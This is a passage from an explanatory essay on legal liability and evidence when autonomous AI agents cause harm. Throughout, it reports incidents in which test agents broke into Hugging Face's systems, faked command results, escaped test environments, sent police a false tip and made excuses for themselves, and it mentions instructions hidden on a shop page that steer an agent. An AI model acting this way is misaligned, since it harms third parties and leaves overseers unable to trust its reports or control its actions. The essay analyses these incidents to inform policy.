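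The California definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face did not count on either ground, since nobody was hurt and the agents were pursuing test scores. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a victim cannot use one to get a copy from the state.

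European rules on software security have shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to give an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports. When an AI agent breaks into a program through an unknown flaw, this duty falls most naturally on the program's maker. That company may know how the break-in happened but not that an AI agent did it or what the agent's instructions were.

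### Getting a log into an American court

A party who offers a log as evidence must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the log genuine. It can, for instance, describe the logging system and show that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying.

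An authentic log can still describe events that never happened. OpenAI's agents, for example, sometimes faked the results of commands. Entries that the surrounding software made automatically deserve more trust than those the agent wrote, and a lawyer offering a log as evidence should be able to say whether the software or the agent made each entry.

American rule-makers have been considering a stricter test for AI evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as one. The party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. According to Proskauer, the committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8–1 to publish a first version in 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explained in *Report of the Advisory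 Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that, after mixed public comments, the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to take the rule forward for now. It produced a revised draft that would ordinarily require a party to call an expert.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. For now, a party may be able to offer AI output without an expert. Responding to critics who feared that Rule 707 would allow such evidence, the law professor Andrea Roth wrote that "the status quo already allows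 this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Rule 707 would in any case not cover much of the evidence about initiative, because a log entry recording that an agent deleted a folder at 2.13 a.m., for example, is not an expert opinion. The rule would apply more naturally if a lawyer offered the results of an AI system like METR's, which read thousands of transcripts and classified the agents' motives, without calling anyone from METR to testify. The draft commentary suggests useful questions for that situation, including what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output and whether the opposing party has access to the system.

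The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes. If a party produced enough evidence that AI had fabricated an item, in whole or in part, the other side would have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The drafters were thinking of fake recordings, but the wording might also cover a command result that an agent had made up.

### Whether a reasoning trace is hearsay

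Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. American courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. The federal rules define a statement as a *person's* assertion, so a machine's output falls outside the rule. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said he had been arrested on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a digital tack marking the place of arrest, north of the border. The Ninth Circuit held that the tack was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, and that concerns about a malfunction should be handled under the rules on authentication.

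Much of the instruction record falls outside the hearsay rule for a different reason. "Never delete anything" is a person's statement, but it is an order, so it asserts nothing that could be true or false. The same is true of a hidden written instruction for an agent to delete a folder.

The reasoning trace is a harder case. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI and offered as evidence the trace in which an agent recognised that it had no authority to attack. Hugging Face's lawyers would tell the judge that the trace is not hearsay because no person wrote it, then ask the jury to conclude from it that the agent knew what it was doing. Their hearsay argument would rely on a rule that treats the machine as a tool, even though they were trying to prove that it had not behaved like one.

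The rule's reference to persons concerns legal status, so the lawyers can accept it and still dispute that every act carried out a human intention. A tracker dog is not a person either, but its barking is still evidence of what it smelled. In the same way, the trace can be evidence of what led the agent to act, without anyone deciding that the agent made an assertion.

The reason for exempting machines from the hearsay rule fits AI agents badly. Furman writes that the rule probably does not apply to AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That makes the remedy useless, but it does not make the evidence more reliable. A program that places a tack may put it in the wrong spot, but it won't make excuses for itself, as Mythos 5 did. Such excuses are more like the faults of a self-interested witness than those of a measuring instrument.

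Extending the hearsay rule to traces would not help much. If a court treated an agent's words as its developer's own, claimants could still use them, because a party's own statements are admissible against it. Even if a court treated the agent like a human employee, a note about what it currently believed or intended would usually be admissible under an exception for statements about a state of mind. Courts would do better to admit the trace and let the other side test it. The closest equivalent to cross-examining a model is to run it again with one fact changed. A developer that relies on a trace in which its model seemed sincerely to think it was in a simulation should therefore have to give its opponent enough access to run that test.

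### What a signed mandate proves

For purchases, some companies are trying to create better evidence in advance. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a system it developed with Google to record what a customer has allowed an AI agent to buy. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez (2026), asks how people can know that an agent is doing what they asked, "and nothing more".

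The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), relies on digital signatures. A signature made with a secret key shows which key signed a document and whether anyone has changed the document since. When an agent shops alone, there are three layers:

1. A credential provider, such as a bank, signs a record that links the customer to a key on the customer's device. It lasts about a year.
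2. The customer's device signs a mandate that sets limits for the agent and names the agent's own key. It lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final purchase, with one part for the payment network and a matching part for the shop. Each lasts about five minutes.

In Mastercard's example, a customer asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software can check the price and the shop before the payment goes through, so an agent that tried to spend $400 or buy elsewhere should fail. Descriptions such as brand, colour and size are included only for information, so an agent with a mandate to buy coffee for under £50 might be able to buy £45 worth of mugs at the same shop.

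After such a purchase, the mandate would be excellent evidence that the customer had authorised coffee and that the agent's key had signed for mugs. It would refute a customer's false claim to have set a lower limit, or a shop's or developer's false claim that there was no limit. But it would not show why the agent bought mugs, because the signatures would be the same whether the model chose mugs, misread the page or followed text that the shop had hidden there. Finding the reason would require the rest of the record.

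A mandate can also misstate what the customer wanted. If the agent turns a spoken request into limits for the customer to approve, any misunderstanding goes into the signed version, and the signature makes it harder to dispute. Each party sees only the details it needs, which protects the customer's privacy but also lets a shop that never saw a particular limit say it had no notice of it. Fourez promises an audit trail for settling disputes, but the specification leaves dispute resolution out of its scope. The specification also doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a server, since no payment network is there to check a signature.

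### Privacy and trade secrets

A record complete enough to rule out hidden instructions contains everything the agent read, including other people's emails, medical details and passwords. Many of those people never chose to deal with an AI agent. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and the Product Liability Directive does not change that law.

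OpenAI raised the privacy objection when the New York Times and other publishers sued it for copyright infringement. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI protested that this broke its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the judge later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names protects people less well in an agent's log, where a folder's title or an email's contents may identify its owner. An investigator may also need those details.

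Trade secrets are a weaker reason to delete records. A developer may reasonably want to keep its standing instructions and training methods from competitors, but a court can limit who reads them. Under the Directive, judges must protect confidential information, and American judges can restrict documents to lawyers and independent experts. Courts can apply these protections only to records the developer has kept.

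The privacy objection is also much weaker for laboratory tests, where all the attacks of summer 2026 took place. Test records mostly contain invented companies and made-up files, so a developer could keep them for years with little harm to anyone's privacy, except where its agents had stolen real data. For customers' agents, a deployer could keep a bare log of actions longer than it keeps the text the agent read, and preserve everything when an agent hits a forbidden boundary or someone complains. That would save the evidence about the café owner's folder if the owner noticed the loss promptly, but it would not help victims like those in Anthropic's tests, who did not know for months that anything had happened.

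## Whether the rules give developers reason to prevent misaligned autonomy

A developer pays nothing for harm that its victims never notice. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach did not know its models had been inside their systems until Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued before then. Economists who study liability count undiscovered harm among the reasons a company may pay for less damage than it causes, and they expect such a company to take too little care.

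### When a precaution is worth buying

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour had been careless. He compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it might have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Economists use the same comparison to predict that a company will take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, if the company must pay for all the harm it causes.

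Suppose a developer is planning a series of agent tests and can spend $200,000 on isolating them better from the internet. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Without the precaution, there is a 1% chance that an agent escapes and does $50 million of damage to other companies. With it, the chance is 0.4%. Expected harm therefore falls from $500,000 to $200,000. The precaution prevents $300,000 of expected harm for $200,000, and a developer that bears the whole loss buys it. A developer that expects to pay for less of the harm may not:

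| What the developer expects | What the precaution saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| It will pay for the whole loss | $300,000 | Yes |
| It will pay half the loss | $150,000 | No |
| It can pay only $20 million | $120,000 | No |
| Victims have a 60% chance of proving its responsibility | $180,000 | No |

The developer will buy the precaution only if it expects to pay more than two-thirds of the harm. Modest reductions in what it expects to pay can combine to bring its share below that level. If the developer bears 80% of the loss and victims have an 80% chance of proving its responsibility, it expects to pay only 64%.

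These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that buys the precaution owes nothing if an agent escapes anyway, so the purchase saves it the full $500,000. Even a developer that bears half the loss would save $250,000 and so would buy the precaution. Negligence can therefore give a stronger incentive than strict liability, but only if judges know what a careful developer would have done and can find out whether this one did it. Both are hard when the developer is testing a kind of model that nobody has run before.

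Negligence also gives the developer no reason to count the harm that remains after it takes the precaution when it decides whether to run the tests. If the tests are worth $300,000 to the developer, it buys the precaution, gains $100,000 and leaves other companies with $200,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability it would cancel the tests, because it would have to pay for that harm and would lose money overall.

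### Charging the user, nobody or the company

If the law treats the act as the user's and the developer owes nothing, the developer saves no money by preventing it. The user has a stronger reason to be careful, which helps where users have some control. The bookkeeping firm, for example, could have taken a few minutes to block its agent from deleting folders. But a bookkeeper can't retrain a model that breaks rules to finish its tasks. Holding the user liable instead of the developer therefore weakens the incentive to prevent harm most when the harm comes from the model's own tendencies. It doesn't weaken that incentive in laboratory tests, where the developer is usually also the user.

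If the law attributes an AI agent's act to nobody because no person intended it, nobody has a reason to prevent it. The hacking statutes work roughly this way, which may encourage companies to delegate more to agents. A company can face prosecution if its employee knowingly breaks into a computer, so it has a reason to give the job to an agent instead. *AI and Liability* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, warns that letting businesses blame faulty AI would create "disastrous incentives", because AI would be cheaper than human writers, lawyers or doctors and would also free businesses from responsibility for its mistakes.

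The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025) made a similar argument for California's bar on the autonomy defence. The institute told the governor that if companies could blame the machine, the prospect of paying for harm would no longer motivate developers to be careful. That is right in principle, but no defendant was known to have won with this defence, so barring it may have changed developers' expectations very little.

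Developers have the strongest reason to prevent misaligned autonomy if the law always treats an AI's act as the company's. A victim then does not have to prove whether the model, the user or an outsider initiated the act, so the developer is more likely to have to pay. But the company the law holds responsible may not be the developer. If a contract statute attributes the purchase of an unwanted espresso machine to the office whose AI agent ordered it, the agent's developer pays nothing. A developer that is liable for everything done with its model, including by criminals, also has to spend money on monitoring its customers. Some of that spending will prevent harm, but some will only make the model less useful to honest people.

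### Whether prices, contracts and insurance pass the cost on

A defender of holding users liable can reply that users pass the cost on to developers anyway. A deployer that faced the whole $50 million loss would pay up to $300,000 more for an agent with a 0.4% risk than for one with a 1% risk. The developer could spend $200,000 making the agent safer and keep the difference. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, they will arrive at the efficient precautions whichever of them the law holds liable.

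The argument works best for large, well-informed customers. Others cannot tell a 0.4% risk from a 1% risk, because measuring the difference might take thousands of replays. Many also have too few assets to cover the full damage. A bookkeeping firm with $1 million in assets would value the safer agent's lower risk at only $6,000, because it could never pay more than $1 million of the damage.

Contracts can also move the cost away from the developer. Penningtons Manches Cooper expect them to be the main way of dividing responsibility in commercial AI supply chains, and a large developer will often be able to dictate the terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model state law that would void contracts requiring others to cover a frontier developer's liability.

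None of these channels applies to the attacks of summer 2026. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about those tests, and the research model behind most of the attack had no buyers who could demand a lower price.

An insurer could give developers more reason to take precautions than a customer could, because it sees losses across many companies and can charge careless ones more. But if it cannot tell whether a developer took a precaution, it will charge the same premium either way, and insurance will weaken the developer's incentive to take it. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often do much less to reduce their customers' risks than scholars had hoped. The risk of misaligned autonomy is also hard to price because insurers have few past losses to learn from.

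### Developers that choose not to look

A developer that tests its agents and finds that they attack outsiders can no longer call such an attack unforeseeable. It has to spend $200,000 on the precaution or risk losing a negligence claim. A developer that never ran the test might spend nothing and argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

Judges can give developers reason to run standard tests by treating the failure to run one as careless in itself. Published incidents help, because every developer can learn from them what to test for. But they do not help with behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Only the developer can look for that in an unreleased model, and if it publishes what it finds, its opponents can use the evidence in court.

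Developers have still looked for incidents. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes two more that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic seems to have found out only by going back through its logs months later. The White House responded by ordering leading AI companies to disclose any incidents they knew about, which requires less of a company that has not searched for them.

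Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, however, told senators in September that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Neither this complaint nor Anthropic's disclosures show how much fear of lawsuits affects what companies look for.

### Developers that choose not to keep logs

Liability can also discourage developers from keeping logs. Suppose that, under strict liability, victims have a 50% chance of proving the developer's responsibility without detailed logs and a 90% chance with them. The developer has four choices:

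| Choice | Precaution | Expected damages | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logs, no precaution | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| No logs, precaution | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Logs, precaution | $200,000 | $180,000 | $380,000 |
| Logs, no precaution | $0 | $450,000 | $450,000 |

In this example, if the law does not require logs, the developer keeps none and takes no precaution. If the law requires them, the developer can still choose whether to take the precaution, and taking it is cheaper. A duty to keep records therefore makes the tests safer, even though the records themselves do not stop any agent.

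Under a negligence rule, careful developers may want to keep logs, because logs can prove they took care. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that better information helps people bring claims but can also help developers defend themselves. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That argument is much weaker under strict liability, where proof of care is no defence. Anyone who proposes strict liability for AI should therefore also propose a duty to keep logs, or a rule that lets courts assume the worst about a defendant that kept none.

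Some evidence from hospitals is encouraging. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The study had no comparison group, so part of the fall may have happened anyway. A patient also usually knows which hospital to blame, whereas someone harmed by an AI agent may not know that an AI was involved.

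### Describing autonomous acts as misuse

On the English view, a developer is usually not liable when somebody misuses its model. If the developer in the original example could persuade courts to treat 40% of autonomous acts as misuse, it would expect to pay for only 60% of the harm and would not buy the precaution.

When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, the company's 2025 answer to the complaint attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product. Public debate can also blur the distinction between misuse and misaligned autonomy. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators who want civil and criminal liability for "misuse", partly to give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents, even though such attacks involve no misuse.

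OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe the attacks of summer 2026 as misuse, but they had no outsider to blame, so this is weak evidence of how they would describe an attack that involved a customer. The obvious remedy is to make the developer prove misuse, since the developer is much more likely than the victim to have a record of the instructions.

### Companies that cannot pay for what they do

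In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, engage in too much risky activity and have less reason to buy insurance. In the example, a developer needs about $33 million in assets before the precaution is worth buying under strict liability, but only $20 million under negligence, because being careful frees it from the whole claim. Shavell found that, more generally, people need fewer assets to have reason to take care under negligence, which is a reason not to assume that strict liability always produces more care.

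The problem extends beyond small companies. According to Kahn, Character.AI, which settled Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. Whatever caused the bankruptcy, people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them. Even the largest developers could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. He would also have courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases that could have been much worse, without the malice or recklessness that courts normally require. The aim is to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before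 a catastrophe occurs, while the developers still exist.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's tendency to misbehave has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and a 1% chance of causing a small incident with $500,000 of damage. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 million, which the developer will never pay in full. To make the developer account for that risk, a court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages whenever the small incident happened.

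The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil's proposal is meant for. The direct damage seems to have been modest, so ordinary compensation would be a small expense for OpenAI, but an agent that breaks into one company might do much worse elsewhere. The proposal addresses developers' incentives to prevent misaligned autonomy better than any other, because they would pay for an agent's tendency to cause harm as well as for the harm it caused.

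Basing punitive damages on the risk of a disaster would be difficult. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a thousand or more. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 200 times the compensation. Legislators could instead set fixed penalties for near misses, but they would then have to estimate the probability themselves.

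### Proposals for strict liability

Some lawyers think American courts could impose strict liability without new legislation. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai compares an AI that escapes its test environment to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). In that English case, water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held that anyone who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes must pay for the damage. American courts do not apply the modern version of this rule to common activities, which Desai sees as an obstacle, but he thinks lawyers could overcome it for AI that gets out of control and is not available to most people.

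A bigger obstacle is that the modern American rule, stated in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of *physical* harm. Stolen passwords and copied code do not qualify, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid might. Desai also says that companies' warnings about their models would strengthen such claims, which gives companies a reason to write vaguer warnings.

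The Future of Life Institute wants states to adopt its model law, which makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm without requiring the victim to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". The last item matters most here, because a victim could win without showing whether the model or a person started the act. But because the law covers only catastrophes, it would not apply to the smaller incidents that Weil wants to use as warnings.

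A second model law, which treats frontier models as products, covers more. According to the institute's summary, it makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, in shares that depend on how much each contributed, and directs courts to consider whether the model had adequate human controls and testing. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would also apply product liability to AI, and the Senate Judiciary Committee defends the bill in its summary as an incentive to put safety before speed.

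Product liability may do little to prevent harm from laboratory tests. The European Union's new directive applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it probably doesn't cover a research model that escapes during a test. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the European debate about who should be responsible for harm during testing.

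The draft SAFE AI Act of December 2026 comes closer than any other bill in Congress to addressing misaligned autonomy. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Government evaluators would also test models inside the companies, even before the models were used internally. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

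Liability for unintended actions would reverse the effect of the hacking statutes, under which a lack of intent protects the company. It would also cover strangers such as Hugging Face, whom contracts and prices do not protect. But if victims had to prove that nobody intended the act, they would need the instruction records and replays that developers control, and developers would have a new reason to blame a user. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to prevent such acts if the law presumed an agent's act against a stranger to be unintended unless the developer proved otherwise.

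Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, in October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when the developers' agents cause harm.

Fines are an alternative to damages, but their size matters. State laws on frontier AI cap total penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If a developer had to pay a $3 million fine only after an agent escaped, the $200,000 precaution would save it only $18,000 in expected fines. A $1 million fine for omitting the precaution, whether or not an agent escaped, would be enough if inspectors had more than a one-in-five chance of noticing the omission. The federal draft that the column discusses would allow fines of up to $1 million per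 violation per day.

### The industry's case

Technology companies argue that liability would slow innovation and make developers pay for what their customers do. Kahn gives three reasons for doubting strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push developers into their customers' businesses. The objection about open-source AI is the most serious. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor every copy or recall them, and strangers can remove the model's safeguards. Strict liability for what the copies do could stop developers from publishing weights. But a developer that cannot recall a dangerous model has, if anything, more reason to be careful before releasing it.

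The third reason follows from the economic model. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the bookkeeping service itself, where it can control the agent's permissions. This could make agents safer, but it would also leave fewer companies in the market. The Future of Life Institute's product bill reduces the problem by exempting a developer if someone else has altered its model substantially and unforeseeably.

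Some legislators have proposed protecting developers from liability in return for disclosure or certification. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits if they published information about how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). In California, a 2025 bill would have presumed that developers of certified AI were not liable, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bar on the autonomy defence. Such proposals encourage disclosure, which helps with the problem of developers that do not look for misaligned behaviour. But they also remove the reason to do more than the certification or disclosure rules require, and nobody can write those rules in advance for behaviour that has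 not yet been seen.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's 2025 law on advanced AI lost its liability provisions and became weaker after industry lobbying.

### What happened when liability changed in other fields

Companies' responses to liability for pollution are probably the best guide, because they involve a decision like the one in the example. A 1998 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to make some parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Akey and Appel found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to others. The increase seemed to come from companies spending less on pollution control once they expected to pay for less of the harm, not from higher production.

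Evidence from oil and gas drilling also supports compulsory insurance. Texas began requiring producers to post a bond or otherwise prove they could pay for environmental damage. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower found that many small producers left the industry and that the environmental record of small companies improved substantially. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production. A similar rule for AI might reduce both accidents and the number of small developers.

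Results from medicine are less consistent. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied US military hospitals, where service members cannot sue over negligent treatment but their relatives can. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits therefore seems not to benefit patients. A developer might similarly add warnings and approval requests that protect it in court without making its agents safer.

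Currie and MacLeod (2008) studied American births and found that complications of labour increased when states capped damages for pain and suffering, but fell when states stopped claimants from collecting the whole award from whichever defendant had the most money. One explanation for the fall is that doctors took more care once they had to pay their own share instead of leaving it to a hospital. Joint liability for AI makes compensation more certain, but a deployer may likewise be careless with an agent's permissions if it expects a wealthy developer to pay.

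The industry's worry about innovation has some support too. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that patenting of new medical implants fell sharply after suppliers of the polymers used in them faced a surge in lawsuits, even though the implant makers were not the ones facing the new risk. The suppliers earned little from implants and could stop selling to the companies that made them. A model developer that earns little from medical or financial customers might also stop selling to them.

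These studies show that companies and professionals respond to liability, but they don't measure how large the response would be for AI. Polluters know how to install a filter, but AI developers may not know how to correct a model's behavior. Anthropic, for example, reduced its models' biased reasoning but could not find a single cause for it. Liability may therefore do more to improve isolation, monitoring and permissions, which developers already understand, than to change what a model tends to do.

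No study appears to have measured whether liability changes AI developers' behaviour. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. The lawsuits probably contributed, but both companies were also facing hostile press coverage and questions from regulators, and neither change concerned agents that attack strangers.

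That effect may be hard to measure even after a law like the SAFE AI Act comes into force. Reported incidents could fall because developers made their agents safer or because they stopped searching their logs.
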